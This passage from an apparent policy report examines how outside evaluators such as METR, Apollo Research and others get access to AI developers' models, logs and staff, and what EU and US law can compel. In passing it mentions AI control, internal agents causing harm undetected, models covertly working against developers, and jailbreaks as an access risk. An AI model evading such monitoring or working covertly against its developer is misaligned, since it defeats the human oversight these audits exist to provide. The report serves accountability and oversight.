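- Control, or whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
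- How much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

METR is mainly concerned with AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, but investigating people who get around an access restriction requires much of the same evidence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's approach to incidents involves reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Someone investigating a leaked login would similarly want to read the session records and talk to whoever approved the account.

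METR also wants to run its own experiments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes it as saying that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That access would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

Evaluators can use experiments to answer questions that they can't settle from transcripts. Suppose a public model refuses to write exploits and the developer says it never learned how. An evaluator with checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) could test whether an earlier copy can write them. If it can, later training may have suppressed the ability without removing it.

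Experiments require computing power as well as permission. A nonprofit may struggle to pay for as much computing as the Hugging Face investigation used. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. A financially independent evaluator that relies on a developer for computing may still have to stop work if the developer withdraws it.

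METR's earlier assessments gave developers considerable control over publication. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies provided their most capable internal models, the models' full written reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

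An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the arrangement in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to provide it too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

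Apollo Research also points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. Access restrictions depend on these procedures too, and someone testing the public version from outside can't tell, for example, whether a contractor's platform sends its records to the main log.

Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. The evidence from Gujarat, where auditors understated pollution at the plants that paid them, gives their argument some support.

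METR's arrangement is stronger. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

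METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can still publish without approval. In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

These terms would suit an audit of a restriction fairly well. Removing customer data would hide which firm misused an account, but METR could presumably still publish how many accounts were misused and how long Anthropic took to notice. A bigger problem is that employee-level access doesn't cover data that employees can't see. If a customer keeps its conversations in its own encrypted storage, METR would also need that customer's permission to read them.

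The publication terms have to prevent redactions like those in METR's November study of research at Anthropic. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence could have helped competitors. The new terms allow Anthropic to redact details of model architecture, so how broadly it interprets "architecture" will matter a lot.

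### Assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI published its own conditions first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had named four areas for outside assessors and seven principles for their work, including time to fix findings before publication. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | Notable limit |
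|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
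| Goodfire | The models' internal activity during training | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is far more than outsiders usually see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company.

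But none of the four is checking who uses OpenAI's restricted cyber models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and says the access falls well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

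An access investigation would need both staff messages and private interviews with employees. The record of a closed alert may contain only the words "false alarm", while the messages show whether anyone looked at the account first. An employee who thinks a manager closed the alert too quickly is also less likely to say so if the company knows about the interview beforehand.

Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to withhold evidence without readers knowing, but they don't give Apollo any more evidence.

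Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but they had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and knew how outsiders got information.

### Keeping outside access secure

Every new evaluator is another person who could leak a secret or lose a password. The contractor's reported role in the Mythos Preview case suggests this risk is real.

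Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine the problem for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from AI developers and evaluation organisations. They group the risks into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
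- jailbreaks and other ways past its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

They then rate the severity of each risk for six types of access, which range from sending a model simple requests to examining its internals, training data and computing infrastructure. The ratings are indicative. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project, although the paper states that its views aren't necessarily Google's.

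The proposed measures follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, on-site reading rooms, and escorts. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team. For an audit of user records, the developer could replace customers' names with codes and reveal a name only when the evaluator needs to ask that customer about its work.

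An evaluator who is given a version of the model without safeguards also has access to the restricted capability. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack. The evaluator's accounts should therefore be on the list of approved users, and someone other than the evaluator should audit them.

Some precautions limit an investigation much less than others. An evaluator who works on a company laptop with an escort can still read the records, but one who may speak only to approved employees will miss what other employees know. A monitoring body should usually accept controls on how evaluators handle evidence and be more sceptical of controls on which evidence they see. If a record is too sensitive for the whole team, one cleared person can read it.

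### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can test a public model without the developer's permission, but the developer may close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, or threaten to sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised computer access a crime. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a researcher can't be sure that "security research" covers getting a chatbot to describe a weapon.

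Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours that protect researchers from legal action if they follow established practices. They want the protection to be narrow enough that a careless auditor can still be liable for harm.

Developers that sign the EU's code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings. To be protected, evaluators must meet conditions such as not disrupting the service, misusing users' data or endangering public safety. The promise is useful, but evaluators may still have to apply to the developer for special access.

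A safe harbour also has to distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers once the developer catches them. Researchers could register their accounts and test plans with the monitoring body before starting. The body would keep the register secret so that the developer couldn't treat those accounts differently. If the developer banned a registered account, the body would confirm the registration. Researchers could then test the public version under the same conditions as ordinary users.

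This helps only with claim 3. A researcher who used a stolen login to test claim 1 would probably be committing a crime in most countries. Testing the login controls of a restricted programme requires the developer's permission or a legal power to test without it.

### What the European Commission can demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe provide the documentation the Act requires, along with any additional information the Commission needs to assess whether they comply.

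The Commission could probably demand records that show whether a restriction on a cyber model works, although the article doesn't mention access logs. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and such a restriction is one way of doing that. The Commission has to explain the purpose of each request, so it would find it much easier to justify requesting a sample of restricted accounts than every customer's conversations.

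Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the information from the developer isn't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This wording seems broad enough to cover a version of the model without safeguards, although it doesn't mention one.

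The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to give access or for supplying misleading information. Neither article gives it the right to enter a developer's offices and copy records, so it may depend on the developer to produce a complete log.

The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories have to give outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. After release, they also have to give a number of outside evaluators free access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, with some exceptions. The developer usually selects these evaluators, which gives it more influence than it has under Article 92.

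### State laws and the White House accord

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American laws. Illinois has the firmest requirement: from 2028, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an annual audit of catastrophic risk by independent, qualified professionals. An auditor could reasonably argue that this includes checking who can use a dangerous capability. But the duty to be audited doesn't by itself give the auditor a right to see particular records, and the developer and auditor may disagree about whether an audit requires user logs or a version of the model with its safeguards off.

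An annual audit may also be out of date for most of the year. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after about three months, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions the evaluator examined.

California regulates the evaluators instead. SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets an organisation apply for state designation as an independent verification organisation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws could make competent evaluators easier to recognise, but evaluators would still need a developer's agreement to start work.

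The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent assessments, and OpenAI says its November programme helps meet that commitment. Since the programme doesn't cover user access, OpenAI evidently believes it can make progress on the accord without anyone checking its restricted cyber models.

| Instrument | Reaches user access logs? | Allows safeguards-off testing? | Who picks and pays the evaluator? | When it applies |
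|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Probably, if the Commission needs them to assess compliance | Probably | The Commission picks, and presumably pays | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Its evaluator provisions concern the model, not user records | Yes, with exceptions | Usually the developer picks; some access is free | Since 2025, for signatories |
| Illinois SB 315 | Arguable | Arguable | Presumably the developer | Audits from 2028 |
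| California SB 813 | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Presumably whoever commissions the evaluation | Designation required by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Presumably whoever commissions the audit | Registration by 2029 |
| White House accord | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | The company | Since September 2026 |

Under a law passed in May 2026, Connecticut can select up to five organisations for a pilot programme that assesses AI systems against its own risk standards. This gives developers less control over who evaluates their systems, though five organisations may have little capacity for long investigations.

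The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department. This would fit the pace of model releases better than the Illinois law. But federal legislation could remove state requirements. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes a leaked Anthropic draft of a variation on this act that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

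Investigators can also use legal powers that aren't specific to AI audits. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an investigation of the industry, can compel companies to produce documents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents including the Hugging Face attack, and courts can order the parties in a lawsuit to hand over evidence. Investigators may be able to use these powers to get internal messages that an embedded assessor isn't allowed to read. However, lawyers usually receive this evidence long after the incident, when the developer may have deleted the conversations they need.
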